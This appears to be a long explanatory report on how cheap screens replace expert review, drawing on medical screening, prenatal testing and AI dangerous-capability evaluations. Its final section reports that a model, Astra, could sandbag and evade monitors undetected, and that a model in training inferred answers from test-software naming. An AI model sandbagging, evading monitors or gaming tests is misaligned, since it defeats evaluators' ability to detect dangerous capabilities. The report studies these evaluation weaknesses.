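The calculations so far have assumed that the expert is always right. If the expert overlooks some true cases, a bad screen will pass too easily. Mohl and colleagues allowed for this when they planned how many transcripts to check. To show that fewer than 5% of transcripts had a flaw, they required about 75 clean reviews by people, who they assumed would find 80% of flaws, and about 120 by a scanner that finds 50%. Each figure is 3 divided by the product of the limit and the reviewer's sensitivity. If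 the experts in the running example find 90% of true cases, the audit needs about 1,670 clean reviews instead of 1,500.

False alarms by the expert distort the estimate more, because nearly all cleared cases are free of the condition. In an earlier example, the review wrongly condemned 5% of non-cases. If experts of that quality reviewed all 8,830 cleared cases, they would recognise nine of the ten misses but wrongly condemn 441 non-cases. The false omission rate would then appear to be 5.1% instead of 0.11%. Even an expert who wrongly condemned only one non-case in 1,000 would make the rate appear nearly twice as high as it is. A second, independent expert should therefore check every apparent miss, which is practical because there are few of them.

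In some fields the reference verdicts are much worse than this. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 60% of labels are correct in widely used collections of vulnerable code. Such labels are too inaccurate to show that a screen misses less than 1% of cases. Farahat found a similar problem with employers' records of which jobs were remote. Of the postings that the model seemed to have wrongly flagged as remote, 86% were remote according to their text.

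The expert's verdict also depends on what information the expert can see. Farahat compared readings made with the salary hidden and visible, and found that the reader's judgement of whether a job was remote tracked pay about three times as closely when the salary was visible. Farahat calls this difference suggestive rather than conclusive. Hiding such information and the screen's own verdict takes little effort, and it removes one way the expert's errors could come to resemble the screen's.

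### Which miss rate a calibrated guarantee controls

Some screens come with a statistical guarantee instead of an audit. The developer tests the screen on a set of reviewed cases, adjusts its threshold, and promises that some error rate will, with high probability, stay below a stated level. The user needs to know which error rate the guarantee covers.

In *SCOUT*, Tommasino and Rinaldi (2026) describe software that outlines the tissue on microscope slides and flags slides whose outline a person should check. They grouped related slides, usually those from one patient, and defined a silent failure as a group with at least one faulty outline that the software had not flagged. They used 128 reviewed groups to set the threshold for flagging. They started with a threshold that flags every slide and loosened it gradually, testing at each step whether the share of silent failures was still convincingly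 below 10%. They stopped at the first failed test and kept the previous threshold.

The guarantee held on 113 new groups, but it covers silent failures as a share of *all* groups, which is misses per case screened. The other two miss rates are different on the same groups.

| Rate on the 113 new groups | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Silent failures as a share of all groups (covered by the guarantee) | 11 ÷ 113 | 9.7% |
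| Faulty groups among those with no flagged slide | 8 ÷ 77 | 10.4% |
| Share of faulty groups with an unflagged fault | 11 ÷ 21 | 52% |

The counts of eight and 11 differ because in three of the faulty groups the software flagged one slide but missed a fault in another (my reconstruction from the published percentages). At least one fault therefore went unflagged in more than half of the faulty groups, even though the software met its guarantee. Only 18.6% of the groups had any fault, so software that flagged nothing would have had a silent failure rate of 18.6%. To meet the 10% guarantee, the software only has to prevent about half of those failures.

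Tommasino and Rinaldi state that the guarantee does not cover the failure rate among accepted slides or in any single source of slides. A user can approximate the false omission rate by dividing misses per case screened by the share of cases cleared, and the false negative rate by dividing by the prevalence instead. In the running example, the 0.2% limit on the false omission rate corresponds to missing 0.18% of all cases, or 8.8% of true cases. A guarantee of "at most 1% misses" would therefore be more than five times too lenient if it referred to all cases, and nearly nine times stricter than necessary if it referred only to true cases.

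### Repeating the audit when the cases or the screen change

An audit or a guarantee applies only to the kind of cases that the experts sampled. In the running example, the false omission rate is 0.11% at a prevalence of 2% and 1.4% at a prevalence of 20%, so an audit at 2% would not support clearing cases at 20%. The screen may also become less accurate when the cases change. When Tommasino and Rinaldi trained their software with slides from a collection called ACROBAT, it failed on 10 of 30 new groups from that collection. When they left ACROBAT out of the training, it failed on 20 of the same 30.

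Changing the screen also makes a new audit necessary. If the developer uses the misses found in an audit to improve the screen, the new version will naturally do well on those cases. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore require new expert verdicts to certify each redesign, though the old verdicts can still guide it.

Trying several thresholds on the same audit and keeping the best-looking one creates a milder version of this problem. Certifying a limit of 1% takes 299 clean reviews for one threshold chosen in advance, but 528 for each of ten thresholds certified together. Testing the thresholds in a fixed order, from most cautious to most lenient, and stopping at the first failure avoids the extra reviews, which is why Tommasino and Rinaldi used that procedure.

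An organisation can spread its audit over time instead of waiting for a reason to repeat it. In the running example, reviewing 125 cleared cases a month adds up to 1,500 a year. If the false omission rate suddenly rose to 1.4%, each month's sample would have an 82% chance of containing at least one miss. If the rate doubled to 0.23%, the chance would be only 25%, compared with 13% at the original rate. A small deterioration could therefore continue for years before anyone noticed.

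The share of cases flagged is also a useful warning sign, because recording it takes no extra work. It rises from 11.7% to 27% when prevalence rises to 20%. But it would hardly change if a new form of the condition appeared that the screen could not detect. Only reviews of cleared cases, or later harm, would reveal it.

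## How a cheap screen changes referral to the confirmatory test

A new screen changes how many cases reach the confirmatory test and which ones. It may refer a smaller share of the people who take it, and those it refers may be more likely to have the condition. But because it is cheap and easy, doctors may use it on many more people, which raises the number of referrals again. It may also look for fewer conditions than the test it displaces. Prenatal screening offers evidence on all four effects, because a blood test introduced in 2011 has displaced much of the earlier testing with needles.

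### From the needle to a blood test

A woman who wants to know for certain whether her fetus has Down's syndrome (trisomy 21, a third copy of chromosome 21) needs one of two invasive procedures. In amniocentesis, from about 15 weeks of pregnancy, a doctor uses a needle to draw some of the fluid around the fetus from the womb. In chorionic villus sampling, usually between 10 and 13 weeks, the doctor takes a small piece of the placenta. A laboratory then examines the chromosomes in the sample. Both procedures can cause a miscarriage. *The implementation and impact of non-invasive prenatal testing (NIPT) for Down's syndrome* (Sebire, Rodrigo and colleagues, 2024) puts the risk at 0.5%, while Danish specialists put it at 0.1 to 0.2%.

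For years, doctors chose candidates for these procedures by the mother's age. Later they used a biochemical screen, which combines her age with protein levels in her blood and often an ultrasound measurement of the fetus's neck. The newer test sequences fragments of DNA that the placenta sheds into the mother's blood and measures the share from each chromosome. An excess from chromosome 21 suggests Down's syndrome. A positive result still needs confirmation, partly because the placenta's chromosomes occasionally differ from those of the fetus.

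Sebire and colleagues give average accuracy figures for both screens. This table applies them to 100,000 pregnancies, assuming 250 are affected by Down's syndrome (own arithmetic).

| | Biochemical screen | DNA blood test |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 70% | 99.2% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 0.09% |
| Women referred | 5,163 | 338 |
| Cases among those referred | 175 (3.4%) | 248 (73%) |
| Cases missed | 75 | 2 |

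For Down's syndrome alone, the DNA blood test leads to far fewer referrals and misses far fewer cases. It also reduces invasive testing because women who would have gone straight to amniocentesis can have the blood test first. At one hospital in South Carolina, the mother's age was the only reason for 45% of invasive procedures in 2010 and for 5.6% in 2022, according to *Trends in Invasive Prenatal Testing, Diagnosis, and Abortion for Fetal Aneuploidy*. The number of procedures there fell from about 300 a year to about 100. Procedures done because of an abnormal DNA test confirmed an abnormality 60.4% of the time, compared with 13.2% for those done after an abnormal result on the older blood tests.

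At 16 specialist centres in the United States, doctors performed 193 amniocenteses and 47 villus samplings a month during a six-month control period. Two and a half years later, they were performing 52 and 18 a month. The share of procedures with abnormal results rose from 6.9% to 15.0%, but the number of abnormal results fell from 16.7 to 10.5 a month. The centres thus performed 170 fewer procedures a month and recorded about six fewer abnormal results. If the mix of patients had stayed the same, about 3.6% of the procedures no longer performed would have found an abnormality. At the miscarriage risks above, the change prevented between two and ten miscarriages a year, while the centres recorded about 74 fewer abnormal results (own arithmetic).

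Those 74 are not necessarily missed cases, because some women may have ended or continued a pregnancy based on the blood test alone, and others may have had the procedure elsewhere. If women act on an unconfirmed positive result, the screen has replaced the expert for flagged cases as well as cleared ones.

### National figures

Invasive procedures in Australia fell by 39.6% between 2013 and 2015, according to a study cited by Sagi-Dain, Singer and colleagues (2021) in *Trends in Non-invasive Prenatal Screening and Invasive Testing*. In the state of Victoria, one pregnant woman in 50 had such a procedure in 2020, compared with one in ten 20 years earlier, according to the Murdoch Children's Research Institute's *Historically low rates of prenatal diagnostic testing in Victoria*. Despite the fall in procedures, the state's database of prenatal diagnoses recorded roughly the same number of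 major chromosome conditions each year from 2013 to 2019, according to *The Annual report on Prenatal Diagnostic testing in Victoria, 2019* (2021). The Victorian data are better evidence than the figures from the 16 American centres, because a statewide database still counts women who change hospitals.

The long decline in invasive testing began before the blood test existed, so the blood test cannot account for all of it. *Older mothers and increased impact of prenatal screening* reports that invasive tests in the Netherlands fell from 5.9% of live births in 2000 to 3.2% in 2013, while the share that found Down's syndrome tripled from 1.6% to 4.8%. It also shows that the mother's age became a much less common reason for testing.

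In Denmark, the DNA blood test made no visible difference to the national rate of invasive testing. Sagi-Dain and colleagues found that the rate fell from 11.2% of pregnancies in 2000 to about 6% after the country introduced a combined blood and ultrasound screen for everyone in 2004. It then stayed near 6% through 2019, although the DNA test had been available since 2013. Israel's rate was about twice as high and also stayed fairly steady.

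Sagi-Dain and colleagues suggest several reasons. Danish specialists regarded the miscarriage risk from invasive testing as very low, and laboratories were moving to chromosomal microarrays, which examine invasive samples in much finer detail. Danish guidelines also offered the DNA blood test only to a limited group, but they doubt that this was decisive, because invasive testing fell in Australia and parts of the United States without public funding or national guidelines promoting the blood test. Nobody has measured how much each reason contributed. The Danish figures show that a more convenient screen does not always displace a confirmatory test that people value for what else it can find.

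The newest large dataset comes from California, where the state programme switched from biochemical screening to the DNA test in September 2022. *Evaluation of prenatal cfDNA screening for trisomies 13, 18, and 21* covers 338,234 pregnancies up to March 2024. The share of women who screened positive fell from about 3% to 0.65%, even though the programme had added a third condition, trisomy 13. Among women who had a confirmatory procedure, a positive result for Down's syndrome was correct 90% of the time, compared with about 5% under the old screen.

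Only about 60% of eligible women with a positive DNA result had a confirmatory procedure, so the 90% figure may not hold for the others. Taken at face value, the figures imply that the programme now finds about five true cases per 1,000 pregnancies, up from roughly two (own arithmetic). A better test cannot explain all of that increase if the old one already found 70% of cases. The programme may have attracted more older women, or women whose ultrasound also looked abnormal may have been more willing to have the procedure. Confirmation still matters because only 31% of positive results for trisomy 13 were correct.

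Referral rates can also leave out tests that fail. In California, 0.67% of women got no result, even after any repeat test, because their blood contained too little placental DNA. This was slightly more than the share who had a positive result. Few of the women without a result had an invasive procedure, but among 132 who did, four fetuses had trisomy 13 or 18. A programme that treated "no result" as a negative result would miss such cases even though the screen had made no error.

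### What amniocentesis and villus sampling also found

The DNA test usually looks for three trisomies and sometimes for abnormal numbers of sex chromosomes. A laboratory with cells from the placenta or fetus can examine every chromosome, so it also finds abnormalities that nobody suspected.

Williams, Rad and colleagues (2015), in *Utilization of noninvasive prenatal testing*, give the best-known estimate of what the narrower test misses. They studied women referred to Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles for genetic counselling and prenatal testing in the two years before the blood test arrived and the two years after. The blood test would have missed 32.4% of the aneuploidies (abnormal numbers of chromosomes) among the women who had villus sampling.

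This figure leaves out amniocentesis, and women whom doctors refer to a specialist centre are more likely than most to have an affected fetus, so "a third of all abnormalities", as people often shorten it, is too broad. Like a false negative rate, it is a share of the abnormalities found, so it doesn't mean that a third of women with a normal blood test have an affected fetus. Williams was on the advisory panel of Natera, a prenatal testing company, so his declared interest would, if anything, have favoured a smaller figure.

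Two other estimates are a little lower. *The rate of invasive testing for trisomy 21 is reduced* (Bjerregaard, Stenbakken and colleagues, 2017) cites a study in Denmark in which 23.4% of the chromosome abnormalities found before birth were of kinds that the blood test does not cover. These abnormalities affected 2.7% of women who had invasive testing. *Three years of clinical experience with a genome-wide cfDNA screening test* (Soster, Boomer and colleagues, 2021) examined 55,517 samples with a broader version of the blood test and reported that the standard version would have missed 25% of the positive results. The study came from a commercial laboratory, and some of the positive results were false alarms.

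The size of the loss also depends on how detailed the laboratory's analysis is. Sagi-Dain and colleagues cite estimates that a microarray finds something clinically significant in between one in 180 and one in 71 low-risk pregnancies. In the table above, the chance that a woman with a normal DNA test has a fetus with Down's syndrome is about one in 50,000. Whoever sets an acceptable miss rate for the blood test therefore has to name the conditions it covers. A woman who hears only that the test detects 99% of cases could reasonably think it checks for many more conditions than it does.

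Some women may prefer not to have the extra information. Microarrays also find variants whose effects nobody can predict, and others that cause illness only in some carriers or late in life. The narrower test may spare parents distress over these findings, as well as a needle procedure. That is a reason to offer a choice, but the narrower test still misses serious conditions.

### Less practice for the people who perform the test

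As procedures become rarer, doctors have fewer chances to learn them. Robson and Hui, in *National decline in invasive prenatal diagnostic procedures*, found that the DNA test coincided with the fastest fall in Australian procedures in 20 years, and warned that training and skills could suffer. *Overview of the impact of noninvasive prenatal testing on diagnostic procedures* (2015) raised the same concern for physicians and trainees. Neither paper tested these predictions by measuring how well doctors performed afterwards.

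Direct evidence is more limited. The South Carolina study cites research in which only 30% of American trainees in maternal-fetal medicine felt comfortable performing villus sampling. That figure measures their confidence at one time, so it doesn't show whether confidence had fallen or whether patients were harmed. *Scoping review*, which surveys the literature on DNA testing in South Africa, cites British guidance that doctors should perform at least 20 invasive procedures a year to stay competent. It also cites studies in which doctors who performed fewer amniocenteses had higher rates of fetal loss. Those comparisons suggest a real danger, but these doctors may also differ in other ways, such as the patients they see.

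Villus sampling at the 16 American centres quickly fell below such a minimum, from an average of about 35 procedures per centre per year at the start to 14 at the end. Including amniocenteses, the centres still averaged about 53 procedures a year each, enough to keep two doctors in practice but not three (own arithmetic).

So far, overall loss rates have not worsened as predicted. The South Carolina study reports that the loss rate after villus sampling has fallen over time, and cites a recent pooled estimate of 0.22% from 8,899 women. Small centres could still have problems that these averages do not show. But even if the risk per procedure doubled, the total number of miscarriages at the 16 centres would fall, because they perform 71% fewer procedures. The doubled risk would matter most to the remaining patients, who are the most likely to need the test. Sending them to a few busy specialists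 would protect them, but they would have to travel further.

### When a screen increases the number of reviews

The total number of reviews is

reviews = cases screened × referral rate

The screen in the running example refers only 11.7% of cases, but it can still increase the number of expert reviews. Suppose that before the screen, experts had time to review only 1,000 cases, which they picked by hand, and that 60 of these were true. Screening all 10,000 cases produces 1,170 reviews, 17% more than before. Now suppose the organisation likes the results and screens another 20,000 cases that nobody had thought suspicious, of which 0.5% are true.

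| | Picked by hand | 10,000 screened | 30,000 screened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral rate | not applicable | 11.7% | 10.9% |
| Reviews | 1,000 | 1,170 | 3,255 |
| True cases found | 60 | 190 | 285 |
| Share of reviews that find a true case | 6% | 16% | 8.8% |

The referral rate barely falls when the screen is extended to less suspicious items, because it wrongly flags 10% of items without the condition, however rare the condition is. Each extra 1,000 items adds about 100 reviews but finds fewer and fewer true cases. A screen reduces the experts' total work only if the number of items screened stays below a limit, here about 8,550. This limit matters less when experts already examine every item, as in the MASAI trial, where AI support let most mammograms go to one radiologist instead of two. It matters much more when experts have been examining only a small part of the material, as is often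 the case in evaluations of AI systems.

Prenatal programmes have screened more people while referring fewer for invasive procedures. *Invasive prenatal diagnostic practice in Denmark 1996 to 2006* reports that the number of women offered screening more than doubled while invasive procedures fell from 6,929 to 3,103 a year, so procedures per woman offered screening must have fallen by more than three quarters (own arithmetic). When the Netherlands offered the DNA test to all pregnant women in 2017, the share choosing screening reached 45.9% within a year and then levelled off, according to Contemporary OB/GYN's *Fetal aneuploidy screening with a noninvasive prenatal test*.

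Some women who would otherwise have refused further testing also took the DNA blood test. Bjerregaard and colleagues compared high-risk women in northern Denmark before and after the blood test became available. The share having an invasive test fell from 70% to 48%, and the share refusing any further test from 26% to 3%. So about half of the women who took the blood test would probably have had no further test before (own arithmetic). The fall in invasive testing in this small group is compatible with the flat national figures, because few Danish women took the blood test.

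Work can also move to another stage. In a study by Wax and colleagues, summarised by MDedge, genetic counselling increased and invasive testing fell after the DNA test became available. Counting only amniocenteses would therefore overestimate the saving in specialists' time.

Easier testing for clots in the lung has accompanied more confirmatory tests. *Simplified diagnostic management of suspected pulmonary embolism* (van der Hulle, Cheung and colleagues, 2017) describes growing use of CT scans and a fall in the share that find a clot, in places to below 10%. The D-dimer blood test should reduce scanning, because a low result in a low-risk patient makes a scan unnecessary. But the paper reports that doctors often order the test when they hardly suspect a clot, or before they have assessed the patient. D-dimer also rises for many reasons other than a clot, so some of these patients will get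 a high result and then a scan they would not otherwise have had.

It is uncertain how much of the increase is due to the blood test. CT scanners also became faster and more widely available, which alone could have led doctors to scan more patients with milder symptoms. Comparing similar hospitals before and after they introduced D-dimer testing would help separate the two causes. Indirect evidence suggests that how doctors use the test matters. Van der Hulle and colleagues cite studies in which following the recommended sequence more closely, for example with decision-support software, reduced both the number of tests and the number of missed clots.

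### Fewer scans at the price of more misses

Relaxing the cut-off also reduces referrals. Under the YEARS rule, the clinician checks whether the patient has signs of a clot in the leg, is coughing blood, or is more likely to have a lung clot than anything else. If none of these applies, the D-dimer level at which the patient needs a scan doubles from 500 to 1,000 nanograms per millilitre.

When 12 Dutch hospitals used this rule on 3,465 patients, 48% did not need a scan. The usual rule with the fixed cut-off would have spared 34% a scan. Van der Hulle and colleagues counted seven clots among the 1,629 analysed patients whom the rule had cleared, a failure rate of 0.43%. The higher cut-off avoided 477 scans, or 68 for each missed clot if it caused all seven misses, and more if it caused fewer (own arithmetic).

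The trade-off looks worse for patients who have had a clot before. In *The diagnostic performance of the YEARS and Pulmonary Embolism Graduated D-dimer algorithms*, Martens, Mai and colleagues (2026) applied two relaxed rules to the records of 188 such patients, 31% of whom had a new lung clot. The second rule, PEGeD, also doubles the cut-off for patients at low risk, but uses the Wells score to identify them. They also describe an earlier study of 516 patients with previous clots, in which doctors used a fixed cut-off.

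| Rule | Patients spared a scan | Failure rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Wells rule with fixed cut-off (earlier study) | 17% | 0% (0–3.4%) |
| YEARS | 46% | 2.4% (0.7–8.4%) |
| PEGeD | 43% | 2.6% (0.7–9.0%) |

The two relaxed rules, YEARS and PEGeD, would have cut scans by at least 43% compared with scanning everyone, but their failure rates exceeded the accepted limit of about 2%. Each missed two clots, both of which the fixed cut-off would have caught. Among patients who were not taking blood thinners, nearly half of whom had a clot, the same two misses gave failure rates of 6.9% for YEARS and 7.7% for PEGeD.

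Only 41 patients had no YEARS items and a D-dimer below 1,000, so raising the cut-off saved at most 41 scans, or about 20 per missed clot. A 2% limit means accepting one missed clot for every 50 scans saved. By that standard, the change was worthwhile in the Dutch hospitals, where it saved at least 68 scans per miss, but saving 20 is not enough (own arithmetic). Raising the cut-off can therefore be sensible for most patients but a mistake for those at higher risk.

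Two missed clots are weak evidence, and the intervals are wide. The failure rates may also be inflated, as in other studies of old records, because patients whom the rules would have cleared were scanned anyway, although both missed clots were in larger vessels. Martens and colleagues consider it too early to reject the rules for these patients and call for a randomised study. But the analysis by Stals and colleagues, which included 2,941 patients with earlier clots, gave failure rates of 3.5% for YEARS and 3.4% for PEGeD. That analysis has much the same weakness. Until a trial settles the question, the fixed or age-adjusted cut-off seems safer for patients with earlier clots.

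### Fewer reviews leave less evidence

Martens and colleagues could identify the two missed clots only because doctors had scanned patients whom the new rules would have cleared. If hospitals adopted the rules and followed them strictly, these scans would stop. Doctors would then discover a missed clot only if it caused trouble, and a later study might report a lower failure rate for the same rule.

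Prenatal testing has the same problem. Williams and colleagues could estimate what the blood test misses because many women were still having villus sampling. As fewer women have the procedure, and most of those who do have had a positive screen or an abnormal ultrasound, the results become less informative about everyone else. The rising share of abnormal results doesn't show how much the blood test misses. A centre that tested only the ten most obvious cases might find an abnormality in all ten, however many it missed among the women it never tested.

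In northern Denmark, 125 women had a normal DNA result, and Bjerregaard and colleagues found no abnormality of the kinds the test does not cover. But only two of the women had an invasive test, because their fetuses were small, and both results were normal. Even if those two had been a random sample, two normal results could rule out only a false omission rate above 78% (own arithmetic). Bjerregaard and colleagues acknowledge that less serious abnormalities may have gone undetected, since most of the babies had no chromosome test after birth either.

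The gap in the evidence is much smaller for Down's syndrome, which doctors usually recognise at birth. Denmark has a national register of chromosome results from before and after birth, so it can count cases that screening missed. But a small missing piece of a chromosome may cause only a speech delay years later, and possibly nobody will connect the delay with a reassuring blood test during pregnancy.

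Random audits would normally provide evidence about the cases a screen clears, but few doctors would put a needle into the womb of a randomly chosen woman just to check a screen. Testing umbilical cord blood from a random sample of newborns, with their parents' consent, would provide some of this evidence without risking miscarriage, though it would miss pregnancies that ended before birth. A programme that plans this sampling before it replaces the older test can also compare the screen with that test while doctors still perform both in large numbers.

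## Automated tests that rule out dangerous AI capabilities

Before releasing a new model, the largest AI developers check whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computer systems. A thorough check takes specialists, laboratory studies and weeks of work, so developers run cheap automated tests first and use the scores to decide whether they need the specialists. A case here is a whole model, and a miss is a model that has a dangerous capability but scored low enough to be cleared.

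### Two-stage testing at the developers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the most explicit version of this arrangement. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research. For each, OpenAI defines a High level, which requires safeguards before release, and a Critical level, which requires them during development as well. In biology, for example, a model reaches the High level if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological threat.

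Every covered model goes through "scalable evaluations", which are automated tests on tasks that stand in for a dangerous capability. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI chooses in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a given capability level. A committee of OpenAI staff, the Safety Advisory Group, reads the results. If the scores stay below their thresholds, the committee may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action. It can also ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study, an attack by human experts or an outside evaluation. When the committee clears a model on its scores alone, the automated tests replace these expert checks.

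OpenAI said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it was improving models more often, sometimes without a major training run, and that testing had to keep up. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the update came shortly after reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews. OpenAI's head of preparedness, Johannes Heidecke, said automation had helped the company strike "a good balance".

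OpenAI has since changed part of the framework. In August 2026, it announced that it would extend the framework to cover training more fully (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*). By November, it had introduced safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). It was still using the old levels that month, when it rated a new model Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

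Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used a different first stage in earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In a preliminary assessment, it checked whether a model was notably more capable than the last one to receive a comprehensive assessment, for example because the new model had used four times as much effective computing power or had six months of further improvements. If it was not, Anthropic did no more testing. This screen measured how much a model differed from one already examined and did not measure danger directly. Anthropic rewrote the policy around published risk reports in February 2026.

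Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on "early warning" tests. Their alert level is set below the level that Google considers dangerous, so an alert should come before a model becomes dangerous. The first version, from 2024, aimed to repeat the tests with every sixfold increase in effective computing power. The September 2025 version kept the alert level. The nonprofit evaluator METR offers smaller developers a template, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, which also starts with low-cost preliminary tests.

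### Three steps from a low score to a clearance

The argument for clearing a model on low test scores has two premises. The first is that the test task is easier than causing the real harm, so a model that could cause the harm would do well on the test. The second is that the testers got the model's best performance. The conclusion is that a low score means the model lacks the dangerous capability.

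If the first two steps hold, the screen's sensitivity is close to 100%, and a high score need not prove that the model has reached a dangerous capability level. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for regulators from May 2026, accepts that some tests can help rule out such a level even though a model can pass them without having reached it.

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on a model released in September 2026, includes a biology test for the Critical level. The model sees laboratory results for about half of a set of changes to a human protein called SHP2 and has to predict the effects of the rest. OpenAI argues that this task is more constrained than designing something new, so a low score may indicate limited Critical capability. Astra scored 0.40, below the threshold of 0.60.

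A model that fails a narrow task may still be dangerous if the task isn't a necessary step towards the harm. If a model is poor at predicting protein changes, for example, someone might make up for it with laboratory trial and error or specialised software. OpenAI's definition of Critical also includes a model that, when connected to laboratory equipment, could make a *known* regulated agent without human help. That requires no new design, but all four of the current Critical biology tests are about novel design, so OpenAI needs other evidence to rule it out, however low a model scores on them.

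The second step is to test the model at full strength. OpenAI uses the highest settings, the best available tools and, for some tests, a version of the model that rarely refuses. Refusals alone can determine whether a model scores below the threshold. On a 60-question test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below the threshold of 80%, but it scored 90% when OpenAI counted refusals and evasive answers as correct. This adjustment gives an upper bound on the score, which a rule-out test needs.

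Time limits can also hide a capability. When OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser without giving it any ideas of their own, it took 29 hours to produce a working attack on a version that lacked some protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. A test that stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. SecureBio, an outside nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, had four business days with Astra, while at least 20 are often necessary under a standard that several evaluators have adopted, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

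A model could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors and found that the model could sandbag undetected. This is evidence that Astra can do this, but not that it is inclined to. The framework's remedy is either to test in a way that overcomes sandbagging or to use a cautious upper bound on what the model could have scored.

OpenAI regards any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better tools and methods. A lower bound can show that a model has a capability but can't rule one out. To clear a model, OpenAI therefore has to assume that the gap between tested and best possible performance is smaller than the gap between its threshold and real danger. It has published no measurement of either gap.

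The third step also fails if the score is a poor measure of ability. In an older biology test, the model had to find the one protein in each group of five that binds to a target. Astra scored 0%, while its weaker predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.6%. Picking one protein at random each time would score about 20% (own arithmetic). The zero therefore probably reflects how Astra answered, perhaps by naming several proteins or none, more than what it knew. OpenAI has retired the test for other reasons. In some runs, a model in training had worked out from the name of a setting in the test software that there was only one right answer.

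Expert assessments can also be falsely reassuring. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's own experts saw Astra break into both a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The results do not contradict each other, because the targets differed, but a developer with only Irregular's result might have classified Astra as below Critical. Zero successes in seven attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 35% (own arithmetic).

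### What developers use in place of a miss rate

None of the three developers' frameworks specifies an acceptable miss rate. OpenAI comes closest by promising tests with "high precision and high recall" (sensitivity), but it gives no number for either.

OpenAI instead compared its models with human experts. For three of the four biology tests at the High level, it set the threshold at about the score that the top fifth of specialists reached. It tested specialists itself for the two sets of protocol questions and, for the third test, used virologists' scores from a study by SecureBio. For the fourth, a test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, the threshold was the score earned by giving the most common expert answer to each question.

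| Test for High capability in biology | Experts tested | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 36 | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published protocols | 19 | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Hands-on laboratory knowledge | not stated | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 12 | 36% | 48% | 63% |

These thresholds are limits by parity, like those that compare a diagnostic rule for blood clots with a CT scan. Doctors can count how many clots the scan misses. The AI thresholds compare exam scores, which don't give a miss rate because nobody knows how many models that score below the top fifth of virologists could still help a novice make a weapon.

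The thresholds are also imprecise. With 12 experts, the top-fifth mark depends heavily on the scores of three or four people. Astra stayed below the threshold only on the published protocols, a test of 108 questions. If we treat those questions as a random sample of such problems, the 95% interval around its adjusted score of 45% runs from 36% to 55%, which includes the threshold (own arithmetic). Astra would not have passed even this test under the stricter rule that Halstensen and colleagues applied to the ends of their intervals.

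There is no group of people whose scores could serve as a benchmark for the Critical level. OpenAI set the thresholds for its three newest biology tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It describes setting them as difficult and calls them preliminary. The thresholds have the same weakness as the surveys of emergency doctors, because experts state what level would worry them without seeing how often that level lets a dangerous model through.

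The rest depends on judgement, with the Safety Advisory Group considering all the evidence together and OpenAI adding unspecified "safety margins". Judgement can catch problems that a fixed rule would miss, such as the zero on the binding test. But outsiders cannot check a margin that has no stated number, and the committee could relax it under commercial pressure without changing any written rule.

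To measure its miss rate, a developer would have to give expert assessments to models that the automated tests had cleared. OpenAI says it uses periodic deep dives to validate its automated tests, but these would help measure the miss rate only if they included cleared models. The small number of models is another obstacle. If experts examined 20 cleared models and found no dangerous capability in any, the false omission rate could still be as high as 14% (own arithmetic). That figure also assumes the models are independent cases, which successive models from one developer are not.

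Developers could measure part of the problem with fewer resources by training a model to have a harmless stand-in for a dangerous skill, instructing it to hide that skill, and counting how often the tests find it. This would measure the tests' sensitivity to hidden skills of that kind, but a model that hides a skill because it was told to may be easier or harder to catch than one that does so for its own reasons.

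### When models outgrow the test

A rule-out test saves expert work only while some models score below its threshold. Once every new model scores above it, the test has a specificity of zero and refers every model to the experts. Evaluators call such a test saturated. It is still safe, because it clears no models.

OpenAI has retired both automated tests it used to assess High capability in cybersecurity, because newer models had saturated them. It is considering retiring two of the four biology tests in the table as well. Astra scored 100% even at its lowest level of effort on ExploitBench, a public test in which a model must turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks.

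Part of that score may come from memory. In one task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that to take control of the program. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, and found two previously unknown flaws. Such tests go out of date quickly, because the next model's training data may include the same flaws.

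METR has the same difficulty with a more general measure. A model's "time horizon" is the length of the tasks it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would take. METR estimates it from 228 tasks, only five of which take a person 16 hours or longer, and it regards estimates above 16 hours as unreliable. In 2026 it could say only that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours.

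The shortage of long tasks limits what METR could rule out. A developer might want to show that a model usually fails at tasks of 16 hours or more. Even if the model failed all five such tasks, its true success rate at that length could be as high as 45%. If it completed three of the five, the true rate could be anywhere from 15% to 95% (own arithmetic). Adding tasks would narrow these ranges, but a skilled person would have to spend at least two working days on each new task to establish how long it takes.

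Astra went through the whole sequence in less than a month. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level because of strong results over the previous few days. It had rated earlier models High at most. On 1 September, after more tests and the expert assessments described above, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical definition. The warning was right this time, but one case is little evidence of how often such warnings are right.

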